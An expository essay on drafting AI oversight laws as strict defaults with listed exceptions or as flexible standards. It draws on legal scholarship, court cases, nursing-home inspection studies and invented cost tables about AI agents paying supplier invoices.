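# Designing AI oversight mandates as strict defaults with listed exceptions

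## What a strict default with listed exceptions is

An AI oversight mandate is a binding rule that requires people to approve, monitor or be able to stop what an AI system does. Legislators can write one as a strict default with listed exceptions, which is a demanding requirement that applies to every covered case except those listed. They can instead write a flexible standard, such as "operators shall ensure appropriate human oversight", and leave regulators and courts to work out its meaning case by case. Both approaches are much older than AI, and most of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from fields such as contract, wage law and pollution control.

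To keep the terms apart, suppose that companies use AI agents (software that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads an invoice, checks it against the company's orders and sends the money. Most payments are fine, but in a few cases the invoice is a duplicate, the amount is wrong, or a fraudster has sent a convincing bill with a new bank account number. The legislature has to decide when a person must approve a payment before the agent sends it. The example is useful because losses are measured in dollars and payments are easy to count.

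### Rules and standards

Economists who study law use "rule" more narrowly than most people, who use it for any binding requirement. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) distinguishes rules from standards only by when their content is decided. The content of a rule is set before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator decides the content of a standard afterwards. For example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid releases of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether the substance was hazardous. Similarly, a speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

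*How to Do Things with Standards* instead distinguishes standards by their wording: a standard contains evaluative or vague terms that nobody can apply without exercising judgment. The two tests usually, but not always, give the same answer. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows a court will follow a particular government study of dangerous substances, a vague ban on such substances works almost like a list. The same would be true of a requirement for "appropriate oversight" of payment agents if the regulator published a detailed checklist and reliably followed it.

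A rule can also contain a standard. If a list of exceptions includes "low-risk payments", a court has to decide after the event whether a disputed payment qualified. A drafter who wants the certainty of a list has to check each entry for standards like this one.

People often assume that rules are crude and standards subtle. Kaplow disagrees, and the examples are on his side. Tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if somebody simply asked it what tax was appropriate, and in a lawsuit over a modest sum nobody commissions a stack of expert studies. How finely a law distinguishes between cases is one choice; whether it does so in advance is another. A rule with a dozen well-chosen exceptions can easily end up more discriminating than a standard that busy officials apply in ten minutes. (Which of the two costs less to run is a further matter, and depends a good deal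 on how often the same kind of case comes up.)

### What makes something an exception

Killing a person is a crime, except in self-defence. That is an exception in the everyday sense, and it looks simple enough until one tries to say how it differs from the rest of the rule. Compare two drafts of the invoice law:

- A person must approve every payment, except a payment to a bank account that the company has used for that supplier before.
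- A person must approve every payment to a bank account that the company has not used for that supplier before.

Both drafts require approval for exactly the same payments. Some legal theorists have concluded that such drafts differ only in phrasing. The legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida argues that they differ in the burden of proof. According to a review of his *Allowing for Exceptions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that whoever enforces a rule must show that it covers the conduct, and whoever wants to escape the rule must then show that the exception applies. The reviewer, Frederick Schauer, had himself thought the difference was only one of phrasing, but found the argument convincing.

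For example, suppose a payment left without approval and the company has lost its records of which accounts it used before. Under the first invoice draft, the company has broken the law because it cannot prove that its exception applies. Under the second, the regulator has no case because it cannot prove that the account was new.

American courts read statutes this way. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, decided in April 2025, university employees sued over their retirement plan under a federal law that prohibits certain transactions and lists exemptions separately. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the Supreme Court relied on a settled rule that when Congress lists exemptions apart from the prohibition, the defendant has to raise and prove them. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with that reading but expected "untoward practical results", according to Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers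 Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* (2025), because lawsuits over common, innocent conduct would now reach discovery, the costly stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. He encouraged trial judges to make plaintiffs respond to a claimed exemption early in the case.

That is a drawback of listing exceptions separately, and it would affect a company with a valid exception. But the ruling also means that a drafter in the United States assigns the burden of proof by where they place the exception in the text, perhaps without noticing, so it is safer to state explicitly who has the burden.

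A rule's wording can also determine how heavy the burden is. Schauer notes that in criminal law it matters a great deal whether a defendant who pleads self-defence must prove it or need only raise it, leaving the prosecution to disprove it. An invoice law could likewise require the company to prove that the account was familiar, or only to assert it, leaving the regulator to disprove it.

An exception also differs from a case the rule doesn't cover. Schauer gives the example of a 20-mile-an-hour speed limit. A runner doesn't break it, because it applies only to vehicles. It does apply to someone driving a gravely wounded person to hospital, who needs an excuse for breaking it. A rule's trigger is the wording that determines which cases it covers. A company that says its agent merely "schedules" payments, while the bank makes them, is arguing that the rule doesn't cover the agent. This is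 reclassification, and because the company claims no exception, it never has to prove one.

### Carve-outs and waivers

*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how US federal law lifts obligations as well as imposing them, distinguishes two forms of exception by scope and timing. A carve-out is written into the rule and frees a whole class of cases. The US health insurance law of 2010, for example, requires businesses with fifty or more full-time employees to provide cover, so a business with forty-nine is exempt without having to apply. A waiver, which the article calls a "dispensation", comes later and frees one applicant, while the duty continues for everyone else. The US aviation regulator, for instance, has granted waivers from its drone rules to operators who proposed a different but equally safe way of flying.

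A drafter who borrows a clause from another statute should look at what it does, because its label is a poor guide. Agencies also use the terms "variance," "exemption" and "no-action letter" for waivers. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly allowed the agency to excuse someone and "exemption" when the permission is only implied.

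Some clauses look like one form and work like the other. Coglianese and colleagues cite an old state law that exempted "all" cities with a population above 165,000 and below 166,000, which was written as a carve-out but worked as a favour to a single city. Other carve-outs are not written as exceptions. A US environmental regulation forbids hospital staff to flush unused medicines that count as "hazardous waste", but most medicines do not. The largest gap in the regulation is therefore in its trigger, and somebody who read only its list of exceptions would miss it.

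Carve-outs are more predictable than waivers, but legislators cannot foresee everything, which is the main reason to allow waivers. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), gives emergencies and poorly fitting laws as the main reasons for granting them, and warns that excusing some companies and not others can create actual or apparent bias. Much depends on how tightly the legislature limits the agency's discretion. A drone operator seeking a waiver has to show that the flight will be safe. The US communications regulator, however, may waive any of its own regulations for "good cause", and Coglianese and colleagues find that statutes granting such powers often contain no meaningful principle to guide the agency.

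### Defaults in contract and in regulation

A default is whatever applies unless someone changes it. The idea is most familiar from contract law, where Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, defines default rules as those that set the parties' obligations when they have not explicitly agreed otherwise. If a contract to deliver flour has no term covering non-delivery, the law supplies a remedy, typically compensation for the buyer's loss. The buyer and seller can agree to replace that remedy with a fixed sum or almost anything else. Some defaults, called penalty defaults, are meant to be replaced. They are deliberately unfavourable to the better-informed party, so that it has to disclose information to get different terms.

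People cannot waive a regulatory default by agreement. The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, for example, requires overtime pay for covered employees who work more than forty hours a week, even if a worker and an employer agree otherwise. The employer is exempt only if it meets a condition that Congress has set. The Supreme Court counted 34 exemptions in 2024 when it took up *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera*, including those for executives, agricultural workers and salespeople who work mainly away from the employer's premises.

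The Fair Labor Standards Act is about as close as existing law comes to a strict default with listed exceptions. The employer has to prove that an exemption applies, as d'Almeida's account would have it, and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *E.M.D. Sales* confirms this. One appeals court had required "clear and convincing" evidence, while six others required only that the exemption be more likely than not to apply. The Supreme Court unanimously chose the lower standard. A legislature that wants the higher one for AI oversight would be wise to write it into the statute.

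The usual reason for not letting the parties opt out by agreement is that someone else could be harmed. Craswell likewise cautions that when a contract affects third parties, the terms the two sides would choose may not be efficient. For example, a company and the vendor of its payment agent might both be happy to skip human approval, but a supplier whose money then went to a fraudster would have had no say in that agreement.

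### Four ways to write the invoice law

With these terms the main options fit in a table. The burdens shown are the usual ones, and a legislature can reassign them.

| Design | The invoice law | Who decides the hard case | When | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat requirement, no exceptions | A person approves every payment | The legislature | When it passes the law | The regulator, who need only show that a payment left without approval |
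| Strict default, closed list | A person approves every payment, except for kinds on a fixed list | The legislature chooses the kinds; a regulator or court decides whether a disputed payment fits | The kinds in advance; the fit after the payment | The regulator on the missing approval, then the company on the exception |
| Strict default, open-ended waivers | A person approves every payment, unless the regulator excuses the company for good cause | The regulator | After the law takes effect, normally before the payment | The company, which must persuade the regulator |
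| Flexible standard | The company exercises appropriate oversight | A regulator or court | After the payment | The regulator, who must show that the oversight fell short |

Suppose a hospital's supplier refuses at two in the morning to release a delivery of insulin until an overdue invoice is paid, and nobody with authority to approve the payment is answering the phone. Under the flat requirement, the hospital must wait or break the law. Under the closed list, it can pay if the list includes an exception for emergencies and it can prove the emergency later. Without that exception, it is no better off than under the flat requirement. Open-ended waivers help only if the hospital applied for one earlier or the regulator can respond at that hour. Under the flexible standard, the agent pays, and the hospital learns months later whether a court considers the payment appropriate.

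Legal theorists disagree about whether a list of exceptions can ever be fully closed. According to Schauer, Richard Posner and Richard Tur hold that judges can always add an unwritten exception because that is in the nature of law. Schauer thinks it is a practice of some legal systems at some times. If he is right, a drafter can make such additions less likely, for instance by stating that the list is exhaustive, though how far that binds a judge will vary from country to country.

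### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any rule that fixes its content in advance will fit some cases badly. It is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. For example, a speed limit of 60 prohibits a careful driver from exceeding it on an empty road but allows someone to drive at 55 in fog. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) connects this problem to how detailed a rule is, and a list of exceptions adds detail.

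Some invented numbers show what the list does. Say one company's agent pays 10,000 invoices a month, of which 20 are harmful. The flat requirement sends all 10,000 to a person, so it catches 9,980 harmless payments and misses none of the harmful ones. (Whether the person notices the problem is another matter. Someone who approves several hundred invoices a day may not.)

The rule could then exempt payments under $1,000 to an account that the company has used for that supplier before. If 7,000 payments qualify and 4 of them are harmful, perhaps because they are small duplicates, a person sees only the other 3,000. Over-inclusion drops from 9,980 to 2,984, and under-inclusion rises from zero to 4.

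Raising the ceiling to $5,000 exempts another 2,000 payments from approval, 5 of them harmful. In total, 989 harmless payments still need approval, and 9 harmful ones no longer do. The first version of the exception avoided about 1,750 needless approvals for each harmful payment it let through, while the increase avoided about 400 for each. The 5 additional harmful payments were all for $1,000 or more.

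## Choosing between a strict default and a flexible standard

The invoice figures cover needless approvals and missed losses. A legislature choosing between a strict default and a flexible standard also has to count the costs of writing the law, of companies finding out what it requires, and of regulators and courts applying it. Economists have compared rules and standards on these costs since the 1970s.

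### The economic case

Kaplow compares rules and standards by when the content of the law is worked out and who pays for that work. With a rule, the legislature pays at the start for someone to study the problem and decide where the lines go. With a standard, much of that work happens later. Each company has to estimate what a court would require, often by paying a lawyer, and if there is a dispute, the court has to work out the answer itself. Rules therefore typically cost more than standards to create but less to interpret and apply.

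The legislature pays to work out a rule once, whereas companies and courts pay to interpret a standard every time a case comes up. The more often similar cases arise, the more a rule saves. Suppose it would cost $500,000 to work out which invoice payments need a person's approval, and a company left to interpret "appropriate oversight" would spend $200 on advice. The two costs are equal at 2,500 companies, and above that number the rule is cheaper. If the law instead covered AI agents that operate the gates of large dams, in a country with forty dams, the standard would be cheaper. Even if each operator spent $5,000 on advice, the total would be less than half the cost of the rule. The cases also have to be alike. If every company's payments raised different problems, one study would not settle them, however many companies there were.

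Kaplow also argues that a company is more likely to comply when it can easily look up what the law requires, so conduct should follow a published rule more closely than a standard whose content is decided later. This matters for human oversight because approval is only useful before the agent acts. If an agent pays a fraudster, a court may decide two years later that a person should have checked the payment, and it may order compensation, but it can't stop the payment.

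A rule can be clear and easy to apply but still require the wrong thing. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) distinguishes three qualities that people tend to treat as one when they call a rule precise. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who must follow it, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

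His example is a US aviation rule that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. The rule's meaning was clear, but it grounded many safe pilots and may have let some unsafe younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the rule's purpose, but people will disagree about whom it covers. A third version uses tables of factors such as blood pressure, eyesight and flying hours. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use.

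Diver then tries adding exceptions to the age limit, which turns it into something like a strict default, and the results are discouraging. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots brings the vagueness back. One for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but a poor guide to who can fly safely. He also expects that handling requests for waivers would use up many of the resources that the simple age limit saved. (Exceptions can also multiply over time, which is a separate problem.)

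Pilots are a hard case, though, because no single fact about a person's health predicts accidents well. An invoice law can base its rule on whether the company has paid a bank account before, which is in the company's records and has some connection with fraud. Diver's objection is much weaker when the drafter can find such a fact, but a drafter who can't find one should take the objection seriously.

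Diver sorts the costs and benefits of precision under four headings, which he adapts loosely from *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974): how many people comply, how badly the rule fits, what it costs to make and what it costs to apply. Which heading matters most varies:

- Compliance matters most when conduct is harmful and easy to conceal, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. That favours precise rules. A skipped approval is also easy to conceal unless the law requires a record of it.
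- A large volume of disputes favours precise rules too, because vague ones make each dispute longer.
- Where mistakes about individual cases are very costly, Diver expects flexible or intricate rules. The harm from a given amount of pollution, for example, differs from one stream to another.
- The cost of making rules is high when many people have to agree, so legislatures tend to choose vague wording. That explains why phrases such as "appropriate oversight" are common, but it doesn't make them good law.

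A statute can be strict in some parts and flexible in others. Diver observes that laws usually define offences precisely but leave penalties flexible, partly because fewer officials deal with penalties and the right penalty depends on more facts. The invoice law could likewise state exactly when a person must approve a payment and leave the size of the fine to judgment.

Diver also suggests testing a draft by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who will have to follow it and asking what it requires in each. The draft is transparent if their answers agree with one another, and congruent if they match the drafter's. The time they take to answer shows how accessible it is. Diver calls these measures expensive proxies, but trying a draft on twenty compliance officers would cost far less than litigation over an ambiguous exception.

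### What goes wrong with rules

In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out several objections to rules written in advance. Such rules produce bad results in circumstances that their drafters did not foresee. People can see exactly where a rule stops and do the same harm just outside it. Rules can also hide discretion, because officials still choose when to enforce them.

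If an invoice law requires no approval for payments under $1,000 to a familiar account, an employee who doesn't want to wait for approval can split a $3,000 invoice into four payments of $750. A drafter can add a clause against splitting, but people will find other ways around the rule. A standard of "appropriate oversight" has no dollar limit to stay under, and a court can treat the four payments as one.

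Most people would expect inspectors to apply a precise rule more consistently than a broad standard, since two inspectors who read the same clear words should reach the same conclusion. Nursing-home inspection is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested this. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared Australia, which introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, with the United States, which had more than 500 federal standards in 1986. Most American inspectors also had to check state requirements, which brought the total above a thousand. One Australian standard requires staff to respect residents' dignity, and another concerns a "homelike environment". At first, the researchers were embarrassed by this wording and expected ratings based on it to be unreliable.

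Researchers tested how consistently the standards were rated in 50 nursing homes in two Australian states. An experienced nurse assessed each home during the official inspection, without discussing the standards with the government team of two or three people. The nurse and the team then separately rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability coefficient for the total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

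Three American studies had found much less agreement:

| Where | What the teams did | Overlap in the violations they cited |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | State and federal teams visited 20 homes, about a month apart | 8% of all violations cited |
| Tennessee | Two state teams visited 21 homes, a day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | State and independent teams visited 13 homes at the same time | 58% of all violations cited |

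These percentages are not directly comparable with the 0.93, because the American studies covered only violations that at least one team had found, while two total scores can match even if the teams found different faults. The 88% is also inconclusive, since it includes homes that both sides passed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that fewer than half of homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and that agreement was no higher on passes than on failures. They accept that an inspector with 500 standards has many more ways to file the same problem under a different number, and they say their hypothesis may be wrong, given small samples and flawed designs.

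Some evidence from Wisconsin also suggests that American professionals could agree fairly well when they had fewer things to judge. Researchers there sent two-person teams to rate homes on just 11 criteria, and the average reliability was 0.78. The ratings had little relation to the number of violations that government inspectors cited.

The two researchers based their explanation on 103 inspections they watched in the two countries. American inspectors could not check hundreds of requirements in one visit, so they decided what was wrong with a home and then searched for a regulation to cite. One said they used about a tenth of the state regulations repeatedly and most of the others never. In Chicago, an inspector ignored a ban on a man and a woman in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet, because neither resident could use it and moving them would have caused distress. He warned the managers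 that a colleague might still cite them. Adding rules had given inspectors more discretion, which is close to what Sunstein would predict.

The study is stronger evidence against long rulebooks than against precise rules, because it did not compare a single precise requirement with a single vague one. An AI oversight mandate with one default and six exceptions is much closer in length to the Australian system, though it could lose that advantage if the list of exceptions kept growing.

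The Australian nursing home standards also had a lot of support. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them, and 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on what they meant. Inspection teams spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and later discussed their findings with the managers. A regulator with forty staff and ten thousand companies using AI agents to oversee could not do anything comparable, so it would be unwise to copy the standards' vague wording without the visits.

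Consistent inspections can also be inaccurate. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that the Australian visits reliably missed problems that took some searching to find. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, but the Australian visits did not detect such errors. A payment agent's mistakes are more like medication errors than unwelcoming decor, because someone has to go through the records to find them.

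### Arguments specific to AI

The main argument for starting with a standard is that regulators don't yet know enough to write good rules. Jonas Schuett and co-authors, in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend beginning with broad principles and adding specific rules as knowledge grows. This fits the economic case well, because when good practice is unsettled, a detailed rule is expensive to write and likely to be wrong, and the legislature may have to rewrite it in two years.

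The argument is convincing for rules on how developers should test a model for dangerous abilities, because the methods keep changing. It is less convincing for a requirement that a person approve a payment before an agent sends it. A legislature needs little technical knowledge to write that requirement, but it does need some to choose the exceptions. Its lack of knowledge could therefore equally be a reason to start with a short list of exceptions and add to it as evidence comes in. The drawback is that people would have to give unnecessary approvals in the meantime, and many of them if most uses turn out to be harmless. Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable also has its own difficulties.

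A different worry is that AI agents undermine an assumption behind much existing regulation. In the Microsoft-funded paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that regulators hold firms responsible because they assume firms can foresee and control the risks of what they do. With an AI agent, the user sets the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it, and it may bring in other agents. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how a bank will use the models, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when several companies' products work together, so nobody in the chain knows about them beforehand.

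Unforeseen harm is a serious problem for a flexible standard. As Reed and colleagues note, legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. A court could well read a requirement for "appropriate oversight" the same way. If a payment agent loses money in a way nobody foresaw, the company may still have complied with the law. Under a strict default, the regulator only has to check whether a person approved the payment.

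But the person who approves the payment may not foresee the problem either. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will stop exercising independent judgment and rubber-stamp what an AI suggests. A list of exceptions also depends on foresight, because exempting a kind of payment means predicting that it will be safe. A strict default is therefore most useful where the reviewer has something definite to check, such as whether the supplier really changed its bank account.

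Some critics of existing AI laws worry more about who decides what a standard requires. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how this has worked under the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, but the bodies writing them missed their August 2025 deadline, and the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the law to 2027 and 2028. In the meantime, developers have been deciding for themselves what compliance means. For example, the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but leaves open what to do if the most accurate system is one that people cannot effectively oversee.

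A developer's internal documents can then become the nearest thing to a benchmark in court. The same analysis proposes testing any draft by asking whether a regulator can judge compliance against something other than the developer's own choices. "Appropriate oversight" fails that test until somebody publishes guidance. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had a similar weakness because it left the meaning of "high-impact" systems to later regulations. Critics objected that they could not evaluate rules that did not yet exist, and the bill died in 2025.

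Agency guidance can make a flexible standard workable, at least for a time. The US ban on employment discrimination does not define a fair hiring test, but federal agencies supplied much of the detail in 1978, in guidelines suited to the paper-and-pencil tests of the period. Just Security argues that employers using AI hiring tools are now filling in the details themselves because no agency has written equivalent guidelines for machine learning. The objection that companies end up defining a standard themselves is therefore strongest when nobody has the duty, staff and deadline to define it. The objection can also apply to a strict default. If the law requires a person to "approve" a payment but doesn't say what the person must see or check, companies will decide that.

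### A worked comparison of costs

To illustrate the tradeoff between these considerations with invented numbers, suppose that companies plan 1,000 deployments of AI agents, of which 100 are hazardous. Oversight costs $10,000 per deployment and prevents an expected $200,000 of harm in each hazardous one. Without any oversight, the expected harm would be $20 million.

Under a flat rule, every deployment has oversight. Under a flexible standard, each company spends $2,000 working out what the law requires. All the companies with safe deployments correctly decide that they need no oversight, but 30 companies with hazardous deployments wrongly decide the same. Under a strict default with listed exceptions, companies claim exceptions for 600 safe deployments and wrongly claim them for 5 hazardous ones. Each claim costs $3,000. The other 395 deployments have oversight.

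| Costs in thousands of dollars | Flat rule | Flexible standard | Default with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 10,000 | 700 | 3,950 |
| Interpreting the law or claiming an exception | 0 | 2,000 | 1,815 |
| Harm from hazardous deployments without oversight | 0 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **8,700** | **6,765** |

The default with a list is the cheapest here, even though it still requires oversight of 300 safe deployments. But this result depends heavily on there being only 5 wrong exemptions. Each one adds $200,000 of harm and a $3,000 claim and saves $10,000 of oversight, so it raises the total by $193,000. With 15 wrong exemptions, the list costs $8.695 million, almost the same as the standard. With 16 it costs more than the standard, and with 22 it costs more than the flat rule.

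Assuming 30 errors under the standard and only 5 under the list can be justified only if someone checks companies' claims. Under the list, a company has to show that its exception applies, whereas under the standard it only has to convince itself that it needs no oversight. Without checks, the list could also produce 30 wrong exemptions, and it would then cost $11.59 million, the most of the three options.

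Changing the other assumptions one at a time also changes the ranking:

| Costs in thousands of dollars | Flat rule | Flexible standard | Default with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 10,000 | 8,700 | 6,765 |
| The standard misses 15 hazardous deployments instead of 30 | 10,000 | 5,850 | 6,765 |
| A claim costs $7,000 instead of $3,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 | 9,185 |
| Each hazardous deployment would cause $1 million of harm | 10,000 | 32,700 | 10,765 |
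| Oversight prevents only half of the harm | 20,000 | 15,700 | 16,265 |

The last two rows are the most important for AI. When the potential harm is very large, even 5 mistakes cost more than the list saves on oversight after the cost of claims, so the flat rule is cheapest. The flat rule becomes cheaper than the list when the harm exceeds $847,000 per hazardous deployment. When oversight works badly, perhaps because tired reviewers approve everything, the standard is slightly cheaper because it wastes less money on reviewers. The flat rule then costs $20 million, the same as having no oversight at all. A drafter therefore can't choose between the forms without some idea of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

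The comparison favors the standard by assuming that no company would pay for oversight of safe deployments. In practice some cautious companies would, because they couldn't tell what a court would require. If 100 did so, the standard's total cost would rise by $1 million.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of writing the law, and Kaplow's point about frequency applies here. On the original assumptions, the list saves $1,935 per deployment compared with the standard. If the list cost $5 million more than the standard to write and maintain, it would take about 2,600 deployments to recover the difference.

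### Conditions that favour each form

A strict default with listed exceptions is likely to be the better choice when:

- the same kinds of case come up often;
- the drafter can identify safe cases by facts that companies already record, such as the amount of a payment or whether they have used the account before;
- a reviewer has something definite to check, and enough time to check it before the agent acts;
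- companies could easily conceal a lack of oversight under a vaguer law;
- someone will check claimed exceptions well enough to keep wrong ones rare. In the example, "rare" means no more than 15 of the 100 hazardous deployments.

A flexible standard is likely to be better when:

- cases are few, or differ so much that one answer won't fit them;
- the law would have to prescribe a technical method that is still changing;
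- the regulator has enough trained staff to visit companies and discuss what they are doing, and some public body has already published guidance or must do so by a fixed date;
- companies could easily rearrange their conduct to stay just outside a clear rule;
- mistakes are cheap enough to put right afterwards.

A flat requirement with no exceptions makes sense when oversight works and a single wrong exemption could be disastrous. It may also be enough when there are so few safe cases that a system for claiming exceptions would add more work than it saved.

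## Using the default to make developers disclose risk

In the cost comparison above, companies claimed exceptions for 600 of their 900 safe deployments but for only 5 of the 100 hazardous ones. A list of exceptions is worth having only if companies use it for many safe deployments and few hazardous ones. The regulator doesn't know which deployments are hazardous, and it can't find out just by asking, because the companies with the most hazardous ones have strong reasons not to tell it. Contract lawyers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, and one of their solutions is the penalty default.

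### The miller and the carrier

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea of using a default to force disclosure. The usual advice was that the law should fill a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have chosen, which saves them from writing it themselves. Ayres and Gertner argued that a term most parties would dislike is sometimes more efficient, because a party who wants a different one then has to ask for it.

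Their main example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier delivered a crankshaft late, a mill could not run without it, and the miller sued for the lost profits. The court held that a carrier is liable for such unusual losses only if it knew about the special circumstances. Under the opposite rule, a miller whose whole business depended on one delivery could pay the ordinary price, say nothing, and leave the carrier with a large risk it didn't know about. Under the *Hadley* rule, he has to disclose that risk if he wants compensation for it. The carrier can then charge him more and take more care with his crankshaft than with ordinary cargo.

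Whether a shipper with a lot at stake tells the carrier so depends on the cost of negotiating a special term. Schwartz and Scott (2016) analyse a simple market with two kinds of shipper. As an invented example, suppose full compensation for delay is worth an extra $60 to the high-stakes shipper, and the carrier would charge an extra $40 for it. The shipper would gain $20, before the cost of negotiating. If negotiating costs $10, he speaks up, and because there are only two kinds of shipper, the carrier also learns which kind the silent ones are. If negotiating costs $30, he stays silent and the carrier treats everyone's goods alike. Economists call the first result separating and the second pooling.

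Separating customers by risk isn't always worthwhile. Craswell points out that a carrier with a mass business may be unable to adjust its prices or its care for one customer, and then it gains nothing from knowing that customer's risk. Some shippers will also forget to ask for the special term and be stuck with a default that suits neither side.

### Whether contract law has any penalty defaults

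Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denies that contract law has penalty defaults. Even *Hadley* is a doubtful example. Most shippers probably lose little when a parcel is a day late, so a rule that excludes unusual losses from damages may be the one most of them would choose, and the miller's disclosure may be only a side effect.

Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults exist and should exist. According to Schwartz and Scott, he uses the term for any rule that induces a party to reveal what it alone knows. One of his examples is a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so that a lender who wants to charge more has to say so. Schwartz and Scott object that parties reveal something whenever they change any default, so nearly every default could qualify. They would keep the term for rules where the disclosure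 lets somebody perform the contract better.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. The narrower definition is more useful to someone drafting a law because it leads them to ask what the regulator will do differently once it has the information.

A more troubling objection is that nobody drafting general contract law could know enough to choose a penalty default well. If carriers owed full compensation by default, Schwartz and Scott explain, shippers with a lot at stake would have no reason to speak. Disclosure would depend on whether those with little at stake spoke up to get a lower price, which in turn depends on figures that are likely to differ between railways, trucks and aircraft. Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, showed how to do without penalty defaults. A carrier could promise everyone full compensation and give a small discount to shippers who say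 how much they have at stake. They would have little reason to lie, because the carrier pays their actual losses either way.

Maskin's discount would not work for payment agents, because a company with a risky agent gains by calling it safe, so a regulator needs more than the company's word. The objection about drafters' knowledge is also weaker here, since Schwartz and Scott were considering rules for the whole US economy and accept that narrower rules have more predictable effects. But whoever drafts an AI law still has to know, at least roughly, what companies would pay to escape the default and what it would cost them to prove their case.

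### When the state receives the information

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applies the theory to public law. He describes a regulatory penalty default as a harsh requirement that a company can avoid by getting the regulator to approve an alternative. Ideally, the regulator approves only alternatives that protect the environment at least as well. To get approval, a company has to disclose what it knows and may have to produce new information. The new information is valuable because a factory is often best placed to study its own pollution but, under ordinary regulation, does better by not collecting the data an agency needs to justify a limit.

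His leading example is California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it exposes anyone to a chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. A business is exempt if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for cancer generally means no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. This is a heavy burden. When the organisation Consumer Cause sued dentists over mercury in fillings, a California court held that the dentists had to prove the exposure safe, even though the plaintiffs offered no evidence of harm.

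Few factories can carry out that kind of risk assessment alone. But the state can publish a numerical limit for a chemical, and a business that stays under it has no duty to warn. Companies therefore had a reason to give regulators toxicity data and help them set limits. California set nearly 300 limits, reportedly without any legal challenge. David Roe, who co-wrote the measure, credits it with an 85% fall in the state's airborne emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. Other factors, such as a federal register of toxic releases and ordinary pollution limits, may also have contributed. Critics call the law draconian, and attempts to copy it failed in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas.

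The carrier has its own money at stake, so it will read what the miller tells it and act on it. When the state takes the carrier's place, an official who approves a bad application usually loses nothing. A carrier that agrees to different terms gives up only its own protection, whereas a regulator that grants an exception gives up other people's. That is a good reason for Karkkainen's condition that the alternative be at least as protective. But the state can apply what it learns from one applicant to everybody, as California did with its limits, while the carrier learns only about one crankshaft.

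### What it takes to sort safe from risky

In an invented example, a safe deployer and a risky one must each have a person approve every payment unless they prove that their system is safe. Proof costs the safe deployer $4,000, since its tests went well and it only has to write them up, but it costs the risky deployer $25,000. Each applies for an exception if proof costs less than complying with the default, so the default separates the two only if complying costs between $4,000 and $25,000.

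| Cost of the default | Cost of proof for the safe deployer | Cost of proof for the risky deployer | Who applies | What the regulator learns from that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 25 | The safe deployer | Who is who |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | Neither | Nothing |
| 30 | 4 | 25 | Both | Nothing |
| 10 | 1 (a bare declaration) | 1 (a bare declaration) | Both | Nothing |

A harsher default is therefore not always more informative. If proof costs one company 4 and the riskier one 25, any default that costs between those figures separates them. If the riskier company could get through for 6, the default would have to cost between 4 and 6, and a drafter would need luck to hit that range. Sorting thus depends on the gap in the cost of proof as well as on the severity of the default. That gap depends largely on the conditions for getting out of the default, which Ayres (2012) calls "altering rules" in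 *Regulating Opt Out*.

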